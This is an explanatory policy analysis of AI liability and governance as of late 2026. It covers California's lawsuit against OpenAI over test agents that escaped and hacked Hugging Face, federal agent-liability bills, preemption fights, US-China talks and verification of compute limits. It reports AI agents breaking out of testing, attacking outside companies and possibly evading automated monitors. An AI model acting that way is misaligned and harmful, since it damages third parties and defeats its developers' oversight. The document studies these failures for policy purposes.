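On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents, including the one on Hugging Face. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that this was the first suit by any state over these attacks. The title page of Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance statute. It does not cite SB 53, although a breach of SB 53 could count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

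Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. This looks like the state's better claim because it requires a false or misleading statement rather than an injured victim, and OpenAI has already admitted gaps in its monitoring.

California's public nuisance claim against OpenAI is more ambitious. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a whole community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Courts disagree about how broadly nuisance law applies. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance ruling against three companies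 for promoting lead paint decades earlier, and the companies later settled for $305 million. Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected a nuisance claim over opioids in 2021.

Bonta anticipates the defence that the agents went rogue. He calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He blames decisions the company made before the test, so the state does not have to explain why an agent took any particular step.

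The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it develops and tests models. It also seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant, the return of money or property acquired through unfair practices, and any profits from those practices. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the company it oversees. The court order could matter more than the money, since it might require monitoring that SB 53 leaves to the developer. But a judge would have to decide what counts as adequate containment and check that OpenAI had achieved it.

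OpenAI told NPR that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had found. Its spokesman told the Associated Press that the company had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The comparison with other laboratories may hurt OpenAI as much as it helps. Common practice is some evidence of reasonable care, but in 1932 an American appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for cargo lost in a storm because their boats lacked working radios, which few tugs then carried. OpenAI can also hardly argue that the danger was unforeseeable if every laboratory knew of it.

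OpenAI and the state also disagree about how open the company has been. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General. The state says the company answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, according to Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. NPR notes that the complaint also relies on OpenAI's own disclosures. Other developers may conclude that what they disclose could be used to sue them. Courts and regulators could reduce that risk by treating prompt disclosure as a reason to lower a penalty and concealment as a reason to raise it.

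### Two bills on liability for AI agents

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, mostly punishes people who break into computers knowingly or intentionally. It is hard to apply when an AI agent breaks in without anyone intending it to. On 1 October Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act to fill this gap.

According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would cover operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. Developers would be civilly and criminally liable if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and did not put reasonable safeguards in place. Federal and state attorneys general could also ask a court to stop them.

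OpenAI was both developer and operator in the Hugging Face attack, and it was testing the models' hacking ability, so it could not have claimed ignorance. A court would have had to decide whether its safeguards were reasonable, which is difficult because, as Chris Painter of METR told senators in September, agents often do too much too quickly for detailed human supervision, and companies rely on other AI systems to watch them (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). A court might accept automated monitoring as reasonable if the company had tested it against agents that tried to evade it. A written instruction not to attack anyone is a much weaker safeguard for a model with strong hacking skills.

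The word "recklessly" also needs care, because in criminal law a person is reckless if she consciously ignores a serious risk, and courts have no settled way to apply that test to software. Prosecutors would probably need to find an engineer or executive who ignored a warning.

Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, a draft released on 7 October, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). An agent's victims often have no contract with its developer. Hugging Face, for example, had none covering OpenAI's tests. How much such a law would help them depends on which obstacle it removes. Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove fault, but they would still have to prove that the agent caused the harm. Access to the developer's logs might help more. A business that lost only income would also need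 a right to recover financial losses.

### Harm larger than the company can pay

Every form of liability is a weaker deterrent when the damage could exceed the company's assets. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion could spend $200 million on a safeguard that removes a 0.1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The safeguard is worth $1 billion to society (0.1% of $1 trillion) but only $50 million to the company, which can lose no more than its $50 billion. A company that considered only its own finances would not buy it, and a small laboratory with few assets would have even less reason to.

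Governments could require AI developers to carry insurance, as the United States does with nuclear plant operators. Those operators must have about $500 million of private cover for each site. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. This gives each operator a reason to care about safety at its competitors' plants. An insurer can also inspect an AI developer and charge it less if it has good safeguards.

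Insurance restores a developer's incentive to reduce risk only up to the limit of the policy. A $10 billion policy against a catastrophe with a 0.1% yearly risk should cost a little over $10 million a year, so a developer that halved the risk would save about $5 million a year, far too little to pay for a $200 million safeguard. Insurers also have almost no record of AI catastrophes to use in setting prices, and in 2025 several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from ordinary business policies.

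Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed in 2024 that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes. If an AI agent does $1 million of damage in an incident that carried a 1% chance of a $100 billion disaster, the court could charge the developer for the $1 billion of expected harm as well. The company would pay while it still existed and could change its practices. The probability would be hard to establish, since opposing experts could easily estimate it at 0.01% or 10%.

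Unlike a fine, a prison sentence for an executive does not depend on the company having money to pay. Murphy says his bill would make the heads of large AI companies "develop responsibly or face prison time", and the superintelligence bill from Sanders and Casar provides for up to 20 years in prison. The United States already punishes some executives without proof of intent. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a company warehouse, because he had the authority to fix the problem. He was fined only $250, and a long prison sentence is much harder to justify without proof of intent. The threat of prison could also stop engineers from writing down their doubts.

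Lawmakers could model a narrower crime on accounting law. Chief executives of American public companies must certify their financial reports, and can go to prison if they knowingly certify a false one. A similar rule could require an AI company's chief executive to certify each year that the company had followed its safety framework. Prosecutors would then have to prove that the executive lied, which juries understand, rather than prove a technical failure. The rule would not help if the framework were poor.

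### Enforcement by December 2026

No regulator or court seems to have fined a developer under the new frontier AI laws. The duties in New York's and Illinois's laws had not taken effect, and the European Commission seems only to have requested information. In California, Bonta's suit was weeks old and no court had ruled on it.

Older laws had led to more legal action, mostly involving chatbots and their users. Florida sued OpenAI in June for negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, among other claims, and sought up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). The state's attorney general also wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable. In October a bipartisan group of eight states sued, claiming that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. Private plaintiffs had filed more than 30 suits over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge,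 British Columbia, Reuters reports. By June, one of the cases accusing AI companies of defamation or wrongful death had ended in a settlement.

In the most expensive known case against a frontier developer, Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers who accused it of downloading pirated copies of their books. The settlement came to about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works.

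## Keeping the rules current, and who may change them

Frontier AI laws contain many numbers and definitions that legislators chose in 2025 or 2026 for models nobody had yet trained. Some of these numbers and definitions will soon be wrong, and legislators have five main ways to revise them. These differ most in what happens if nobody acts.

| Device | Who decides | How fast | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
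| Sunset clause | Legislature | On a fixed date | The rule ends |
| Definition an agency may adjust | Agency, sometimes with a legislative veto | Usually months | The old definition stays |
| Regular recommendations | Agency advises, legislature votes | About a year | The old definition stays |
| Outside technical standards | Standards bodies | Often years | Companies have a duty but no agreed way to meet it |
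| Capability trigger | Whoever tests the model, often its developer | At once, in principle | The duty never starts |

### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would have displaced some state AI rules for three years. Representative Trahan called the expiry date a "forcing function" in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. She contrasted it with Section 230, the 1996 law on websites' liability, which Congress has never had to re-evaluate.

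The federal duties on transparency and audits would have expired at the same time as the preemption of state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A shared expiry date gives both sides a reason to negotiate, because developers would again be subject to state laws and safety advocates would lose the federal rules. But if Congress were deadlocked in 2029, the audits would stop whether or not they were working.

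Congress can fail to renew even a law that both parties broadly support. It let the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which protects companies that share information about cyber threats, lapse for about six weeks in autumn 2025. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that political objections to the government's cybersecurity agency helped delay a long-term renewal.

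Sunset clauses suit emergency powers better, since the danger is supposed to be temporary. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order to stop a model would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The Commerce Secretary could renew a final order only with a new finding of danger.

### Definitions that officials can change

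The FRONTIER Act would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise its thresholds for computation, revenue and spending. According to a summary of the U.S. House bill, the thresholds would be reviewed at least every two years, and a change would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. The delay does little harm because raising a threshold only releases companies from duties. It would matter much more if officials could also lower the thresholds to cover a dangerous model.

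The European Commission can raise or lower its computation thresholds, and the change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object within three months, a period they can extend by another three. Under a 2025 American bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, legislative inaction would instead block an update. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of the systems the bill covers, but Biometric Update reports that it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

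Delegation also needs an agency that can do the work. The FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary 180 days to write three sets of rules, including those for licensing verifiers. But *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, points out that the bill creates the office in a single line of its definitions. An Under Secretary without staff could easily miss all three deadlines.

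The Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* objects to official discretion itself and calls for the threshold for government action to be as clear-cut as possible, to make political misuse harder. This is a good argument for defining emergency powers precisely. It is less persuasive against letting officials adjust a computation threshold by published rule, because the new threshold applies to every developer.

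### Recommendations to the legislature

SB 53 leaves changes to the rules with California's legislature. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but the legislature has to pass a bill to change them. If it acted on the first report during 2027 and the new law took effect in January 2028, a year would have passed since the report was due. In that time, time horizons would grow eightfold if they kept doubling every four months.

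The legislature can also ignore the advice, and the department's short list of definitions leaves out "critical safety incident", the definition that mattered after the attack on Hugging Face. California's officials needed a separate executive order to begin reconsidering it. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (Emerging Technology Observatory, 2024), a Senate bill, would also have had the Commerce Secretary recommend changes to its definition of a covered model at least every two years.

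### Duties that start when a capability appears

With a capability trigger, a rule takes effect when a model reaches a set level of ability, so legislators don't have to predict when that will happen. For example, once a model succeeds at half of the test tasks that take a skilled person a week, a law could bar its agents from altering the software that monitors them without a person's approval. The rule would impose no burden until a model reached that level, and would then apply immediately.

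A duty that starts when a model reaches a set capability depends on someone detecting that it has. METR's measurements were unreliable above 16 hours until at least the autumn of 2026, so they could not have shown when a model reached a 40-hour working week. If the developer runs the test, it can also dispute the result, as OpenAI did when it said that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the autonomy that would have triggered extra safeguards. A law could reduce both problems by naming an outside tester and setting a fallback date on which the duty starts regardless of test results.

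### Late standards and the European postponement

Legislators often state a goal in law and leave the technical detail to a standards body, whose experts can revise it without a parliamentary vote. The EU's AI Act does this for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls part of a medical device. Companies that follow the official European standards are presumed to comply with the duties those standards cover.

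The standards were not ready in time. Many member states were also slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules, and businesses complained about the cost of preparing for requirements that nobody had fully specified. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a postponement as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The resulting law entered into force in July 2026, days before the main high-risk duties were due to begin.

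| High-risk systems | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Systems used in listed areas such as hiring, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission had wanted the duties to start some months after it confirmed that standards were available, and no later than these dates. Legislators chose fixed dates instead. That was probably wise, because industry experts do much of the drafting in standards bodies, and a flexible start would have given them a reason to work slowly. Even so, companies that prepared on time have learned that they might have saved money by waiting.

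The postponement did not cover the duties on general-purpose models, which include the EU's rules for frontier developers. Those duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine developers followed a year later as planned. They stayed on schedule partly because of the Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote in about ten months, giving developers a detailed way to comply before the formal standards existed. Such a temporary code seems to be the best protection against late standards, provided somebody revises it.

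### South Korea's grace period

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect as scheduled on 22 January 2026, but the science ministry promised not to impose fines for at least a year. It said it would investigate only exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or violations of human rights. The statute leaves the computation threshold for its safety duties to a presidential decree, which the government can amend without a vote in the National Assembly. The decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and adds further conditions.

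A grace period gives companies time to learn the rules while the duties remain law, and ending it takes no new legislation. However, the ministry decides how long the period runs beyond the minimum. Korea's grace period weakened deterrence little, since the maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000.

### Federal floors and ceilings

In the United States, the argument is mainly about which government may revise the rules. A federal floor sets a minimum that states may exceed, while a federal ceiling prevents them from requiring more. If Congress required developers to report serious incidents within seven days, a floor would let New York keep its 72-hour deadline, but meeting California's 15-day deadline would no longer be enough. Under a ceiling, New York would lose its shorter deadline, and developers everywhere could take seven days.

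The most drastic recent proposal, led by Senator Ted Cruz in 2025, would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, with almost no federal rules in their place. The Senate voted 99–1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

President Trump then tried to achieve something similar without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).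 He is right that an executive order cannot repeal a statute, but the threat of lawsuits and lost funding can still change which laws states pass.

MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that the funding threat led Virginia's legislators to hold back, even though the Commerce Department missed its deadline for listing the onerous laws. In February the White House wrote to a Utah Senate leader that Republican Doug Fiefia's frontier AI bill was "unfixable". The bill, which had cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia later unseated a sitting state senator, so opposing the White House on AI evidently did not ruin his standing with Republican voters.

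### From the June draft to the November rework

The Great American AI Act offered the states' opponents a better bargain than the moratorium had, because it included federal duties. It would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, while still letting states regulate how people deploy and use them. Roll Call reports that it would have displaced a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarking AI content. Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", with state attorneys general still able to enforce the federal standards. For a developer, this differs little from preemption in practice, because the states could help enforce the rules but could no longer revise them.

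Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft turned a minimum standard into a maximum one. In a joint letter, 203 state legislators from 42 states opposed the three-year freeze.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, narrowed the preemption. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas connected with catastrophic risk: transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect minors, enforce general laws and set rules for their own purchases of AI. The word "new" could be read as sparing existing laws, although Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at the three existing state statutes. Companies and states would probably have to ask a court which reading is correct.

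On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a reworked bill with "floor preemption", meaning it would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may advance the bill without Obernolte's support.

A federal floor is hard to apply when a state law is stricter in one respect and weaker in another. Suppose federal law requires a report within seven days of any loss of control, while a state requires one within 72 hours but only if somebody is hurt. A court that compared the laws clause by clause might keep the state's 72-hour deadline, whereas one that compared them as a whole might displace the state law entirely. The bill should specify which comparison to use and who makes it.

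### One national rule or fifty experiments

The best argument for a national rule is that a developer trains a model once for the whole country and can't easily train a separate version for each state, so the strictest large state ends up setting policy for people who never voted for its legislature. The White House calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with implications for foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The federal government also has classified intelligence that no state can match.

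The argument from cost is weaker, at least for frontier models. In the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI*, Obernolte warns against "50 different state requirements" for every product. The Computer & Communications Industry Association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that preemption would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, but about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, an estimate based on the association's own assumptions. Few state AI bills target frontier models, and the three main frontier laws share most of their requirements, though they differ on audits and reporting deadlines.

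CSIS argues that the states can serve as "laboratories of democracy". They have tried several approaches that Congress can now compare, including Illinois's mandatory audits, which legislators in California and New York had considered and dropped. States can also correct their mistakes sooner than Congress can. But these experiments lack a control group, because the same few companies operate everywhere and tend to follow one set of practices.

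OpenAI favours a middle route it calls "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible laws that later become the national standard. Engadget reports that in August the company described state laws as a possible foundation for such a standard. The idea is realistic, because the FRONTIER Act has already borrowed heavily from California's law. It also suits a company that can afford to lobby in every state capital. It does not settle whether states could set stricter rules than the eventual national standard.

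### Congress after the November elections

The FRONTIER Act had made little formal progress by the time Democrats won both chambers. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven other bills from the original package passed the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. At that point, Obernolte, who called the process "frustratingly slow", hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined package in December.

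Because the bill expires on 3 January, its supporters will almost certainly have to reintroduce it. It would then have to pass committee and both chambers, with support from some Senate Republicans, and either Trump would have to sign it or Congress would have to override his veto.

National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts that frontier safety bills will gain momentum and that preemption will become "far less likely", since Democrats generally treat federal rules as a minimum that states can exceed. Leaving out preemption could make those bills harder to pass, because it is what the White House and much of the industry want from a federal law. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, argues that they can get it only through a bipartisan deal. Trahan's changes to her bill make it easier for Democrats to support but give Trump less reason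 to sign it.

He would probably veto a strict standalone bill, but not necessarily every bill. Legislators could attach AI rules to a spending or defence bill that he is reluctant to reject. They could also offer a ceiling limited to a few subjects in exchange for compulsory audits, though many Democrats would object. In an October survey, 66% of registered voters wanted more AI regulation, which may make some Republicans more willing to negotiate after their losses.

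Democrats can investigate without new legislation. House committee leaders have already asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, though no statute requires it. New binding rules may come sooner from the states, where the elections gave Democrats 30 governorships and full control of six more state governments.

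## International cooperation

Laws passed in California or the European Union bind only the developers that do business there, and a model trained elsewhere can still break into a Californian company's servers. If a country slows its own developers, it alone loses revenue and some of its lead, while every other country also benefits from the lower risk of disaster.

### Why countries hesitate to act alone

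Suppose two countries, A and B, are each deciding whether to make their developers hold back dangerous models. In this example, which uses invented figures, a country that does so loses 6 units, but its restraint also makes both countries safer, which is worth 4 units to each. The table gives A's result first, then B's.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 2, 2 | −2, 4 |
| A races | 4, −2 | 0, 0 |

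A gains 2 units by racing, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both race and get nothing, although each would have got 2 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to AI companies, which face much the same choice.

Promises alone don't help, because either country can promise restraint and race in secret. Verification can deter this. Suppose inspectors catch a cheating country with probability q, and the other country then starts racing too. Cheating is worth 4 × (1 − q) on average and keeping the agreement is worth 2, so a country gains by cheating only if q is below 50%. Inspectors can therefore miss nearly half of all violations and still deter cheating. But they have to detect violations quickly, because a country that cheats for a year before anyone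 notices keeps much of what it gained.

The result also depends on how dangerous governments think AI is. If each country's restraint were worth only 2 units to each of them, both would be worse off holding back than racing. If it were worth 7, each should hold back whatever the other did. Two governments that disagree about the danger will struggle to agree on anything else, so sharing evidence is important even though it is the mildest form of cooperation.

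### Shared evidence and shared tests

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the main attempt to give governments a common account of the risks. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, leads more than 100 experts who summarise the research but make no policy recommendations. Because a yearly report is slow for this subject, the writers also publish shorter updates.

The UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and write an annual summary of the evidence. The Assembly approved their appointment in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. The panel's work overlaps with Bengio's, but in countries without a frontier developer, governments may trust the panel more because they helped appoint it.

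Several governments also test models together. National AI institutes formed an international network in November 2024. Its ten founding members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Kenya and the EU, but not China. In joint exercises, members run the same tasks on the same models and compare results, which shows how much a score depends on the tester's choices. Any future agreement would need this work, because if American and Chinese testers got different scores for the same model, their governments could not agree on whether it had crossed a limit.

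### Summits, the UN and a treaty

International AI summits have gained participants since 2023 but now pay much less attention to AI's risks. In November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that recognised AI's potential for catastrophic harm. At Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. The Paris summit of February 2025 gave more attention to investment, and the American and British governments declined to sign its statement. Anthropic afterwards called for "greater focus and urgency" on several subjects, including AI's risks. About 90 countries and organisations endorsed a declaration at New Delhi in February 2026, but it dealt mostly with spreading AI's benefits.

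The General Assembly also set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Every UN member can take part, including the many countries that are affected by frontier AI but have no say in its development. The dialogue cannot adopt binding rules.

The UN Security Council can adopt binding resolutions, but any of its five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can veto them. On 23 September 2026, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei briefed the council on AI's risks. The briefing created no legal obligations, but Chinese and Russian diplomats heard the warnings of two American developers.

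The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the closest thing to binding international law on AI. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the EU. Signatories on 5 September 2024 included the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and the EU, and Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine signed in 2025. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe members. It had not met that requirement by the end of 2025, and its status a year later is unconfirmed. American ratification would normally require a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

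Even if it were in force, the convention would do little about frontier models. It leaves out national defence and lets governments exempt activities that protect national security. Each government also chooses whether to apply the convention's rules directly to private companies or deal with those companies by other means. Research on unreleased systems is exempt too, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. OpenAI's test in July might fall within that exception because its agents broke into an outside company, Hugging Face, but somebody would have to argue that the break-in interfered with human rights.

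### The US-China exchange

President Trump and President Xi Jinping ended a summit in Washington on 25 September 2026 by agreeing to keep talking about AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House called the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and promised another exchange "by November 2026". China's State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said the next exchange would be "in November 2026". Otherwise the texts match closely. The two countries will exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

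China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that Chinese and American officials had held their first AI dialogue during trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The dialogue was the first under that arrangement, but officials from both countries had also discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024.

InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that the White House did not say when the US-China incident channel would start, which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy consultant Paul Triolo says that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. The United States has no federal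 law requiring such reports. California has one, but its officials decided that the Hugging Face attack fell below its reporting threshold.

Suppose an American company's AI agents escape during a test and shut down a hospital's computers in Shanghai. Chinese investigators trace the attack to American servers and have to decide whether the American government ordered it. American officials could call promptly to explain that it was an accident and help stop the agents. But they would make the same call if their government had ordered the attack, so they would need to provide evidence, such as the agents' logs. Those logs could reveal how the company trains and monitors its models, which the United States does not want China to learn.

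A channel also works only if both governments are willing to answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) sensibly recommend that the two governments get into the habit of talking before a crisis.

It is unclear whether the November session of the US-China AI dialogue took place, as no account of it seems to have appeared. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng chaired the first session in September. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes a speech on 10 November in which Bessent said the work had begun and that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese newspaper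 group UDN, reported that both sides had confirmed a session for 27 November.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting included this, and according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. In 2024, President Biden and Xi reached a narrower understanding that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. So far, the new understanding rests on one official's television interview. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech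 disputes linger*.

### Proposals to slow down together

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a short letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* counted 1,134 signatures at launch, some from chief executives and chief scientists, and the total later passed 1,200. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace of automated AI development. Mowshowitz emphasises in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. This probably helped the letter attract signatories who disagree about whether a slowdown is necessary.

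In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly. The essay sets out three steps, starting with embedded evaluators. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

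Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He says researchers can learn far more from today's models, and that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger. This is a good explanation of what a slowdown would be for, but a slowdown would help only if companies used the time for safety work. A developer that must wait to train a model could easily improve its algorithms instead.

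The order of the steps is also disputed. The Toda Peace Institute, which works on conflict and disarmament, objects that risks on the scale Amodei describes extend beyond the countries in a democratic coalition. It wants a UN process on verification before the next major advance in AI, with a leading role for the countries most exposed to biological and cyber attacks. A UN process would be more legitimate, but 193 governments would take far longer to agree than a few companies in one country.

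On 30 November Anthropic, acting alone, postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making future models more capable. The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay calling for limits on how far AI's abilities may exceed people's, and for common standards so that careful companies don't lose out to faster ones.

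The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Amodei wants Congress to impose a similar wait of 60 to 90 days on every developer. The difference between two weeks and two or three months shows roughly how much more restraint a company would accept if its rivals had to match it. Even a six-week wait sets a company back against its rivals because, as Amodei points out, American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

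### Competition law

Companies that agree to slow down together risk breaking American competition law, which forbids agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade. A promise by several developers to delay their products looks a lot like a cartel restricting supply. The government can prosecute, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

An article in Lawfare argues that legal uncertainty discourages developers from working together on safety, and that the problem is most acute for a coordinated pause. It quotes a leading developer saying it expects to "slow down or temporarily pause" if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. A company can usually announce its own intentions lawfully, but if its rivals make matching announcements and they all stop, a court might infer an agreement.

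*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett, proposed that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities should pause certain work, and that other developers should pause related work once they learn of the failure. They would resume after putting adequate safeguards in place. Developers would take a considerable legal risk if they agreed to this among themselves. It would be safer for each of them to hire the same auditor separately and follow its advice.

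Officials could also issue guidance on what companies may discuss, as Anthropic has urged, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). But guidance does not bind private plaintiffs, and the next administration could withdraw it. The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives companies a defence against competition suits if they act under a voluntary agreement that the government has approved and supervises. The simplest solution is a statute that makes every developer wait, since obeying a law does not require an agreement between competitors.

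### How a limit could be checked

Laws or company agreements in the United States would not reassure China, or vice versa, unless each country could check what the other's developers were doing. A limit on large training runs would be the easiest to check, because these runs need so many specialised chips.

Governments could start by registering advanced AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's supply, so a register could track each chip from the factory to its owner. It would miss smuggled chips, chips sold before the register existed, and chips that a foreign company rents through the cloud. Ten thousand unregistered chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, could reach the American threshold of 10^26 operations in about 290 days. Amodei supports a bill that would track Nvidia's exported chips more closely. But Bessent says China is ordering few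 of the Nvidia chips it is still allowed to buy as it tries to develop its own. If it succeeds, foreign sales records will cover less of its computing power.

Data centres are harder to hide than chips. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, a site with 100,000 chips uses about 140 megawatts, which satellites and electricity records should reveal. A site with 10,000 chips uses about 14 megawatts and looks like any other data centre. Inspectors could count the chips but would struggle to tell what the chips were used for, because much of modern training involves a model generating answers and learning from them, which resembles serving customers.

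In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed having chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights they were working on. Their owner would have to produce a training record that matched. If a secret run used 5% of the chips in a data centre, inspectors who checked 60 chips at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the chips involved. The inspectors would need a complete list of the chips, and hardware that neither government could tamper with. Nobody has yet shown that such a system works between rival states.

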